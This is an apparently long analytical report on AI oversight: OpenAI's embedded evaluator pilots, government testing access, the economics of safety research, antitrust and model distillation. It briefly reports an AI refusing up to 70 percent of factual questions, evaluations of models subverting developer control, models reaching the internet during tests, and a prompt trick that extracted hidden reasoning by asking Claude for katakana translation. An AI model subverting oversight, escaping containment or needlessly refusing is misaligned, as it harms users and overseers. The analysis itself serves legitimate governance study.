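OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set common protocols for the four organisations, covering secure work on site, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and publication, but the agreements differ a good deal.

| Organisation | Staff and time | Subject | Materials | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records, approved staff | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions, and Apollo may explain their effect |
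| METR | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run; later, OpenAI's monitoring | Checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, monitoring records | Under OpenAI's common protocols |
| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers | What happens inside models during training | Model internals | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |
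| Transluce | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks from early December | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety-case documents | One report, on released models only; OpenAI may request redactions, and Transluce may state their effect |

Apollo Research has the broadest assignment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training encourages a model to subvert control, whether tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it happens when staff use models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo planned one report on the first question and another on the other three.

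METR's first assignment is narrower but gives it more freedom. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will look for misaligned behaviour (behaviour the developer didn't intend) in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Within that run, METR decides what to search for and what to prioritise. This freedom matters because the assignment includes failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, which OpenAI can't list in advance. But OpenAI and METR agreed on only one run, so the public would learn little about other models if METR found no problems.

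Goodfire's work is closer to consulting than auditing, since its main readers are OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count for much as independent scrutiny.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. OpenAI screens the embedded staff for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and provides workspace, devices and computing power. Transluce takes no payment. It can request more access during the six-week pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee,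 an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The two organizations intend to conduct a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled its terms.

Transluce will examine at least one model that only OpenAI's employees can use. The committee will get the complete findings, but the agreement allows Transluce to publish only those on released models. This is a serious restriction, because internal use before release is one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside a company. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving OpenAI's staff, it could tell OpenAI and the committee but not the public.

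Apollo's main restriction is that it may publish something an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it by other means. If an engineer mentioned that a team skipped a safety review to meet a deadline, Apollo would need a record of this or OpenAI's confirmation before publishing it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but not the conversation.

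In return, OpenAI gave up some control over publication. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. In June, by contrast, OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's whole post. Readers of the new reports should at least be able to tell where evidence is missing, which seems to me the most valuable concession in the agreements.

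### The dispute over "employee-like" access

Two days after the announcement, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee approaches Apollo's team and OpenAI has not approved that employee in advance, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

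OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations. The company expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time, and pointed out that they can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with the assessors, said they were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

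The critics are right that the pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. NPR reports that he promised "employee-like access" to internal company systems, but the pilots offer only selected models, records and conversations. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI could reasonably answer that its employees can't see everything either, but employees can talk to colleagues without asking permission.

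According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thought this looked like a retreat from the pledge, but was still glad of the programme because OpenAI had started it voluntarily and the partners were credible.

In early December the dispute shifted from what OpenAI had promised in September to what it had promised in November. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" OpenAI had intended to give, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) includes both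 statements, along with a memo in which Nightingale judged that Apollo did not have enough access to assess the claims it was supposed to.

If Meinke described OpenAI's offer correctly, it was narrower than even the first of the two stages of Apollo's work. OpenAI had promised that the first stage would cover several models, both released and unreleased, along with monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour. Chen's use of "initial" suggests that OpenAI may have meant to start with training and open up the rest later, but that wouldn't explain why the offer fell short of the announced first stage. The public can't check Meinke's account because neither side has published the offer.

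With access to part of one training run, Apollo could say something about whether that part encouraged subversion, but almost nothing about whether models had attempted subversion in internal use. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Nightingale's researchers thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive result. An inconclusive report could be worse than none if people hear that outsiders audited OpenAI and assume the auditors found nothing wrong. Apollo's right to explain its limits reduces this danger for those who read the report.

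Apollo also took a risk by complaining, because it depends on OpenAI's goodwill for this pilot and any later one. Chen's reply shows that OpenAI minded the complaint. An evaluator that wanted to be invited back might have kept quiet, which is a reason to give less weight to the other evaluators' silence.

### Anthropic's pledge

Anthropic pledged to host embedded evaluators before OpenAI did, but it appears not to have published comparable agreements. METR has continued to assess the company from outside. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, lists an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic, dated 22 September. In November METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. According to NPR, that report prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to using AI to build more powerful models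 autonomously.

Anthropic shows METR some things, and the results can be uncomfortable. But assessing one question doesn't give METR the ongoing access an employee has. OpenAI has received most of the criticism for breaking its pledge, partly because it published enough detail for critics to compare with the promise. Unless Anthropic has made arrangements it hasn't announced, it has done less than OpenAI to carry out its own pledge.

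### The UK institute

Governments also send evaluators, and the best known, the UK's AI Security Institute, reportedly lost early access to some models in September. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly relayed a *Politico* report that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A senior US official defended the request by saying "they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

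That is hard to reconcile with the institute's record, since it had typically tested models before release and had evaluated Mythos Preview in the spring. Perhaps the official meant that American testers should go first, which would delay the institute's testing rather than ban it. By Kelly's count, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. But Anthropic did work with METR on Opus 5.5, so it had not stopped sharing models with outsiders altogether.

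Neither company had answered Kelly's request for confirmation when the article appeared, and it is unclear whether the institute received the models after the American review. If the institute got them after release, it could still look for dangerous abilities, but its findings would come too late to affect the release decision.

The institute had little recourse, because its access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the two governments' testing bodies as voluntary. Even when the institute did get a model, it could not always complete its evaluation. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute was unable to verify the safeguards in the final configuration of GPT-5.5. The public had to rely on OpenAI's own testing, which the company said had confirmed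 that the final version blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak it had verified.

### Leaks, rivals and staff time

Companies have legitimate reasons to limit what evaluators see. An evaluator might leak secrets or lose them to hackers, carry ideas to a competitor, or take up the time of busy staff. Each problem has partial remedies, some of which OpenAI has adopted.

Secure rooms address leaks by having evaluators work on the company's premises and devices and inspecting anything that leaves. They also keep powerful models in one place, which has become more important. OpenAI disclosed that its models, running with reduced safeguards, reached the public internet during outside cybersecurity tests, including one run by the UK institute. These incidents justify caution about sending such models to outside evaluators, but they do little to justify keeping evaluators out of OpenAI's offices.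 The Hugging Face attack suggests that OpenAI's own containment wasn't reliable either.

The disadvantage of a secure room is that the company may be able to watch the evaluators. If it learns exactly what they test, it can train its models to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes tests designed to prevent this. Google DeepMind staff say that in these tests "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The computation for one confidential biosecurity benchmark took just over a minute, so this protection need not be slow. However, it suits a fixed list of questions better than an open-ended investigation, where each finding determines what the evaluator wants to see next.

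A clean team is the usual way to keep confidential knowledge from reaching rivals. When two competitors discuss a merger, a small separate group examines the confidential data and tells everyone else only what they need to know. An evaluator could similarly separate its staff who work inside OpenAI from those who assess Anthropic. OpenAI's protocols already include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cool-off periods, during which a person who has seen its secrets must avoid certain other work.

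Such rules are a heavy burden for small organisations. METR assesses several developers, and if a cool-off period applied to the whole organisation, METR might have to choose one of them. Applying the rule to individuals would be less of a burden. It would still be stricter than the rule for many of OpenAI's own researchers, since California law generally prevents employers from stopping staff from joining a competitor. OpenAI already accepts the risk that hundreds of employees who know its methods in detail will take that knowledge to a competitor, so it can probably accept the same risk from six evaluators.

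Staff time is a weaker objection. If each of Apollo's six evaluators took up a full day of an employee's time every week for four months, the total would be about 100 days, less than half a year's work for one person. The burden could still be considerable if it all fell on the few people who understand a particular training run, and it would grow with the number of evaluators. That is a reason to schedule interviews, but not to keep evaluators out of Slack, because they can read messages without taking up employees' time.

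None of these measures helps researchers who have no agreement with a company. They use ordinary accounts, and the terms of service may forbid the tests they want to run. A company can close their accounts or threaten to sue. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer two "safe harbours" for good-faith safety research: a promise not to take legal action over it and a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for it. Researchers would have to follow rules on disclosing what they found. The second promise may matter more, because a company can suspend an account in seconds without going to court.

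The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, contains a version of both promises. Signatories promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators for publishing their findings, as long as the evaluators meet conditions such as protecting user data and giving the company notice. They also agree to give enough evaluators free access to the most capable versions of the models they have put on the market, including the models' written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. The code makes an exception for models that a company can show to be about as safe as others already assessed.

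Both OpenAI pilots with a fixed length are longer than the 20 business days that the code calls for in most evaluations, even allowing for the Christmas holidays during Transluce's six weeks. But the code's commitment to free access covers only models on the market, so evaluators still depend on agreements like OpenAI's for access to models that a company uses only internally.

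## How AI companies fund and publish safety research

Outside evaluators can check only the safety work that a company has chosen to do. That choice depends partly on spillovers, the benefits of research to people who did not pay for it. Safety research tends to have large spillovers, because a method that stops one company's model from deceiving people will often work on a rival's model too.

Suppose a method costs $12 million to develop. It is worth $5 million to each of three companies and $30 million to everyone else combined, or $45 million in total. No company will fund it alone, since that company would spend $12 million to gain $5 million.

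Now suppose a company that kept the method secret could win customers worth another $8 million by selling the only model with this protection. Its gain rises to $13 million, so it funds the research and withholds the result. The other companies and the public miss out on benefits worth $40 million. The $8 million doesn't offset this loss, because the company takes it from its rivals.

| | Gain to each company that pays | Gain to society |
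| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody funds the method | $0 | $0 |
| One company funds and publishes it | −$7 million | $33 million |
| One company funds and withholds it | $1 million | −$7 million |
| Three companies split the cost and publish it | $1 million | $33 million |

The example's assumption that a secret method does nothing for the public is too pessimistic, because people who use the company's own model would be safer. If they account for a third of the public benefit, society ends up $3 million ahead, which is $30 million less than it would gain from publication.

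A grant could solve the problem. The funder would have to offer at least $8 million on condition that the company publishes, since the company can make $1 million by keeping the research private. Alternatively, the companies could split the cost, paying $4 million each. With exactly three companies, this deal is fairly stable, because if one dropped out, the other two would have to pay $12 million for $10 million in benefits. The project would then collapse, and the company that left would gain nothing. With a fourth company, any three could afford the project, and each would rather be the one that doesn't pay.

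### Counting papers and people

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They counted a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked at one of the companies. They assigned each paper to one category based on its title and abstract.

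Thirty-nine percent of the papers were about human feedback (better ways to train models on people's judgements), and 24 percent were about interpretability. Only one was about model organisms, which are simple demonstrations of deception or similar behaviour that researchers use to test remedies. None were about multi-agent safety (the risks when AI systems interact) or controlling AI systems that might have harmful goals.

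Companies don't publish everything, so Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company would gain from each kind of research in reputation, regulatory compliance and more useful products. Human feedback, which began as a safety technique, does well on this test because it also made chatbots more helpful and less likely to offend customers. Gains like these can raise the company's own $5 million in the example until it covers the cost.

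They expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design (for instance, building systems with formal proofs of how they will behave), and thought these areas might progress slowly without outside funding. They did not list control, even though it had no papers, so they apparently expected companies to become more interested in it. Their analysis left out the values of staff and leaders, which may matter at companies whose founders cited AI risk as a motive.

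*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a newer and much larger count, used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. The model classed 2,328 as safety papers. The safety share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026.

The categories in the two counts don't match exactly, so the comparison is rough. The table combines alignment training with scalable oversight, and adversarial robustness with red-teaming, to bring the conference categories closer to the older ones.

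| Area | Three companies, 2022 to mid-2024 | Conferences, 2019 to 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback and oversight | 39% | 27% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 28% |
| Robustness | 13% | 25% |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 11% | 2% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0% | 2% |
| Model organisms | 1% | 0.2% |
| Control | 0% | 0.4% |

Outsiders have therefore done little to fill the gaps that Delaney and colleagues identified, at least at conferences. Tests for dangerous abilities are much rarer in conference papers than in the companies' own output, perhaps because the tests are most informative on frontier models. But a lot of safety research appears only as preprints, reports and blog posts, so the conference figures probably understate how much work is done in newer areas such as control.

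Google DeepMind staff helped write 107 of the conference papers, OpenAI staff 74 and Anthropic staff 51. Together, the three companies contributed to at most about a tenth of the papers. Most of the recent growth has come from researchers with no known link to a specialist safety organisation or funder. In 2019, 5 of the 9 papers had such a link, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 with retrievable text.

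Trends within the companies are harder to determine. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort 378 titles that the same three companies had published by the end of 2025. The share about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. But the count gives a short blog post the same weight as a major paper, and Anthropic's share may have fallen only because the company started to write more about its products.

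Staff numbers suggest that safety is a small part of what these companies do. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, published in March, Olson (2026) counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at four companies, or 3.4 percent, according to Mentat, a site that rates AI news. OpenAI had about 200 of them and Elon Musk's xAI had two or three. The total depends heavily on how one counts people whose work makes a model both safer and more useful.

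Spending on computing power is even harder to observe, and companies' promises do not reliably predict it. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of superhuman AI. *Fortune* reported in 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, that the team never received the promised computing power.

### What companies share and withhold

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with simulated misuse. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety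 Risks* that such cross-testing can reveal problems that a company's own tests miss. The exchange also posed little competitive risk, since neither company had to reveal how it trained its models.

Methods are more sensitive. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Staff said it had also become harder to publish results that could help competitors or make Google's Gemini models look bad. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* reports that safety researchers at the company had similar complaints about getting permission to publish. A delay does less damage than permanent secrecy. If the method in the example stayed useful for two years, publishing it six months late would cost others about $10 million of the $40 million they stand to gain.

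Some companies also share information about how fast they are progressing. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a record of how well its successive base models predicted unseen company code. METR calculated from these data, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Rivals can learn from the data that faster progress is possible, but not how to achieve it, so OpenAI gave the public a useful warning while giving up only a modest competitive advantage. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement, though, because they have neither the models nor the code.

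Withholding a result is sometimes the right decision. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found in cryptography and were adding safeguards against using their models to develop new attacks. They had told the US government about the weaknesses. Immediate publication could harm the public, and two rivals that both know of such findings gain little advantage over each other by withholding them. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because other countries and companies may make the same discoveries.

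### Grants, fellowships and public money

Companies also pay outsiders to do safety research. The AI Safety Fund, run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started in 2023 with more than $10 million from four companies and several philanthropists. OpenAI set up its own $10 million grant programme the same year. For its 2026 fellowships, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. It asks fellows to aim for a public result such as a paper, which addresses the secrecy in the example. But fellows mostly work with open models and public services, so the fellowships don't give them deep access to Anthropic's own models.

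Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is by far the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research. In 2025 it invited applications for $40 million in technical safety grants. It received 120 acknowledgements in the conference papers, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. Researchers in areas that companies neglect therefore depend heavily on one funder's judgement.

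The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, which pools money from governments, companies and philanthropists. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of up to £1 million, along with computing credits from Amazon. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had selected its first 60 projects. OpenAI said its contribution would not affect how the institute chose projects. Pooled funding avoids the free-rider problem among the companies that join, and lets an organisation that doesn't sell models choose the research. But £27 million would pay for only about three methods at the price in the example.

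### Gan: publishing capability findings

Safety findings are underfunded partly because rivals also benefit from them. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers what would happen if rivals benefited in the same way from capability findings, which make models stronger. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on capability research, while safety research stays at 5 percent. A company that arrives first is more likely to win a commercial prize, but faster progress leaves less time to learn how to make models safe, and a catastrophe at any company destroys the value of all three.

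Let *V* be the reduction in cumulative risk from one more month of delay, *r* the monthly discount rate and *N* the number of companies. If a common rule set the same pace for everyone, the companies would accept the delay whenever *V* was at least *r*, because one of them would win the prize anyway. A company that sets its own pace accepts the delay only if

*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's value. The discount rate is multiplied by *N* because each company counts only its own share of the risk it adds. The rest of the expression reflects the chance to take the prize from a rival. With Gan's figures (*r* = 0.25 percent, *κ* = 0.075 and *π* = 0.5), the company demands a risk reduction of about 8.3 percent for each month of delay, 33 times what the common rule requires.

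If every company publishes its capability findings immediately, nobody can get ahead, so the term for the prize disappears. Each company's research also speeds up everyone equally. A company's own research gives it only a third of the speed it would get by keeping its findings separate, which matches the third of the risk that it bears. The condition returns to *V* ≥ *r*, the same as under a common rule.

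| Arrangement | Computing power spent on capability research | Months from automated coding to AI better than top experts | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate, secret research | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Separate research, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule, or full and immediate publication | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

In this model, publication slows the race by removing the reason to pay for research, which is the effect Arrow worried about. Gan treats this loss of incentive as a benefit because the research is dangerous and the model leaves out what customers gain from better AI. The same loss would be harmful for safety research. Gan notes that publishing safety findings has different effects but does not model them.

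In a related calculation, producing safety knowledge 25 percent faster would cut the risk from 75 to 63 percent if companies kept the same pace. But they would respond by racing harder, so the risk would fall only to 66 percent. Sharing safety findings would probably have a similar effect, with about a quarter of the risk reduction lost because companies speed up.

The exact percentages deserve little weight. Gan took the 75 percent risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose the value of *κ* that produces that risk. If the risk is 25 percent instead, a common rule still reduces it to 3.8 percent. The argument for delay also depends on safety knowledge accumulating over time. Otherwise, even companies under a common rule would have no reason to slow down.

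In practice, companies would also publish later and less completely than in Gan's model, and their publications would reach foreign competitors, which the model leaves out. If American companies had to publish everything while Chinese companies published nothing, the contest would continue between countries.

### Tsoy: when customers pay for safety

A company can profit from safety research by charging customers for a safer product, whether it publishes the research or keeps it secret. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it in customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency pays for the mistake. The provider first decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms can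 add safety training of their own before they compete for customers.

The provider bears none of the cost of accidents, but firms will pay more for a model that causes fewer of them. Because the provider captures only part of what the firms save, it always does less safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit, as long as the firms still do some themselves. Under subscription fees, it collects a fraction *φ*^(1/(1 − *ρ*)) of the amount of safety data that would maximise that profit, where *φ* is its bargaining power, between 0 and 1, and *ρ* measures how well its general data carry over to the firms' particular tasks. If both are one half, the provider collects a quarter of that amount.

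If the provider does so much that the firms stop their own training, it can end up doing either too little or too much. It can do too much because each firm will pay a lot to avoid being the only one without the safer model, even though an advantage over rivals is worth nothing to the industry as a whole. With three firms selling moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from unrelated to identical), a provider that charges subscription fees does too little if its bargaining power is below 0.6 and too much if it is above.

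Tsoy finds that minimum standards, fines for accidents and subsidies can all increase investment in safety. Standards and fines reduce profits, and very strict ones could drive the provider out of the market. Subsidies avoid this but need public money.

These results apply to ordinary mistakes, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. Tsoy's model assumes similar firms, perfect enforcement, and an AI model that doesn't let any firm drive out its competitors. In its main version, the provider doesn't worry about its reputation, though real developers clearly do. Industry profit leaves out harm to the public, so a provider that does enough for its customers may still do too little for everyone else. In the example, customers might pay for the $5 million of benefit but have no reason to pay for the $30 million.

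### Does competition law prevent cooperation?

Companies that split the cost of a safety method or agree to slow down together risk breaking US antitrust (competition) law. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that fear of antitrust law is a central reason AI developers don't cooperate more. A researcher who finds a flaw that affects a rival's model may need a lengthy legal review before contacting the rival. In late 2024 the government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and getting advice from the agencies on a particular plan often takes months. The head of the Frontier Model Forum testified that antitrust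 concerns had kept its members from even discussing how to counter distillation.

Most of this evidence comes from the companies, their lawyers and people who want to change the law. The article discloses that its writers gave input on a bill that would do so. Companies may also be more comfortable blaming antitrust law than rivalry. Still, a legal department can block a project over a small risk of a very expensive lawsuit, so the fear may be real even when the project would be legal.

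Antitrust law explains the lack of some kinds of cooperation better than others. A company can publish a safety method without an agreement with anyone, so antitrust is a poor excuse for keeping it secret. Joint research is usually defensible too, and the National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason. Just Security objects that the Act suits formal contracts better than urgent exchanges between researchers, but a planned $12 million project could easily have a contract. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

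An agreement to delay models is much riskier, since it restricts what companies sell. It is also the kind of cooperation that Gan's model supports most strongly. In the model, if one company alone slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only a little, and the industry gets 27 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring.

On 15 September 2026, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working on safety measures with its two main competitors. Within a week, the three companies and Musk's SpaceXAI faced an antitrust suit. The suit alleges that they coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). It makes the lawyers' caution easier to understand, though it doesn't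 prove that the companies did anything illegal.

Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord, which commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. They also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan cites a law firm's warning that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

### Guidance or an exemption

The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration sees the request as an attempt to keep out competitors. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Another American official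 said enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed collaborations before judging them (Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*).

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for a joint slowdown a ruse. That may be unfair to some of the people making it, but a slowdown would benefit the leading companies commercially, since they could spend less on new models and keep selling the old ones.

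Most of the experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One said industries have long used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that the agencies could legally weigh public safety against a loss of competition, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected engineers' claim that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public. That expert still preferred guidance to legislation because guidance is easier to change as the technology develops.

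Guidance tells companies what federal agencies intend to do, but it doesn't bind private plaintiffs or stop claims under state law, as the September lawsuit illustrates. Just Security notes that in 2014 the agencies issued reassuring guidance on sharing information about cyberattacks, and Congress still passed a statute the following year to settle the matter.

In July 2026 U.S. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a similar measure for AI, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would let companies share information and help each other with specified risks, including weapons development, theft by hostile states and loss of control over AI. They could also agree to delay or limit a model if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to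 prove that it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security purposes. The attorney general could still seek to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

The protection for sharing information is fairly narrow. It doesn't cover price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts or exchanging information about prices and costs. Companies that receive information must also have internal controls to limit its use for other purposes. The protection would help with the urgent exchanges that Just Security describes, and it seems unlikely to harm competition much.

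The provision on delays is more worrying. The explicit ban on price-fixing and market division applies only to information sharing, so the public would have to rely on the test of purpose for protection against improper delays. Companies would have to notify the government but could go ahead without its approval, and the notice would be exempt from public disclosure, so customers might never learn why a model was late. The bill also covers agreements to limit the "testing, or evaluation" of AI, which companies could try to use to defend a joint restriction on outside evaluators. They would have to convince a court that the restriction was for security, but a researcher who had lost access would first have to find out that the agreement existed.

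## Copying by distillation and competition from open-weight models

A company can keep its papers and training records secret, but its customers see its model's answers, and some of them work for rivals that can train their own models on those answers. Other developers let anyone download models that are nearly as good as the closed ones. Frontier companies therefore have less exclusivity than their secrecy suggests, though they usually stay a few months ahead of open models.

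### How distillation works

Suppose a developer wants its own model, the student, to get better at repairing software. The developer sends 100,000 programming problems to a stronger model, the teacher, and records the answers. It discards the answers that fail automatic tests, then fine-tunes the student to make the remaining ones more likely. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the sum of −log *p*(*y* | *x*) over the remaining pairs, where *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the student would give the teacher's answer *y* to problem *x*. With enough examples, the student also gets better at similar problems that were not in the set.

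A developer can also use the teacher as a grader. The student attempts a task many times, the teacher scores each attempt, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring behaviour more common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used Claude this way. It also calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and says frontier companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

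The student model learns only from the teacher's answers, without access to its weights, design or training data. The student's developer still needs chips and a capable model to start from. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the copies about as good as ChatGPT, but targeted tests showed that the copies had mostly picked up its style and improved little on tasks the training examples didn't cover.

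Developers have since become more interested in a model's written reasoning, which shows how it reaches an answer. Anthropic normally shows customers only a summary of this reasoning. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026) describes an attacker who asked the model to translate its working memory into Japanese, using only katakana.

Distilled models don't automatically inherit their teacher's safeguards. Classifiers that screen requests stay on the teacher's servers, and the student learns to refuse dangerous requests only if its developer includes refusals in the training data. Anthropic warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep such protections, but developers can add their own. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot, one of the companies Anthropic accuses of illicit distillation, deliberately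 reduced its model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights.

### Accusations and replies

The public dispute began in January 2025, when OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026 OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. That month Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it had counted nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns and attributed three quarters of the exchanges to Alibaba.

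| Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Anthropic's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Collected reasoning, and answers to political questions that would satisfy censors |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Used hundreds of accounts and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release |
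| Alibaba | 151 million | Ran the largest campaign Anthropic had seen, from May to July 2026 |

This much data is cheap compared with training a frontier model. If each of the 151 million answers had 1,000 tokens, they would cost about $7.5 million at Fable 5's output price. Answers ten times as long would cost $75 million, or 5 percent of the $1.5 billion training bill in the earlier example.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the developers reportedly bought access from resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with ordinary ones. Anthropic says it identified the developers from internet addresses and details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check this because only Anthropic and its partners have the records.

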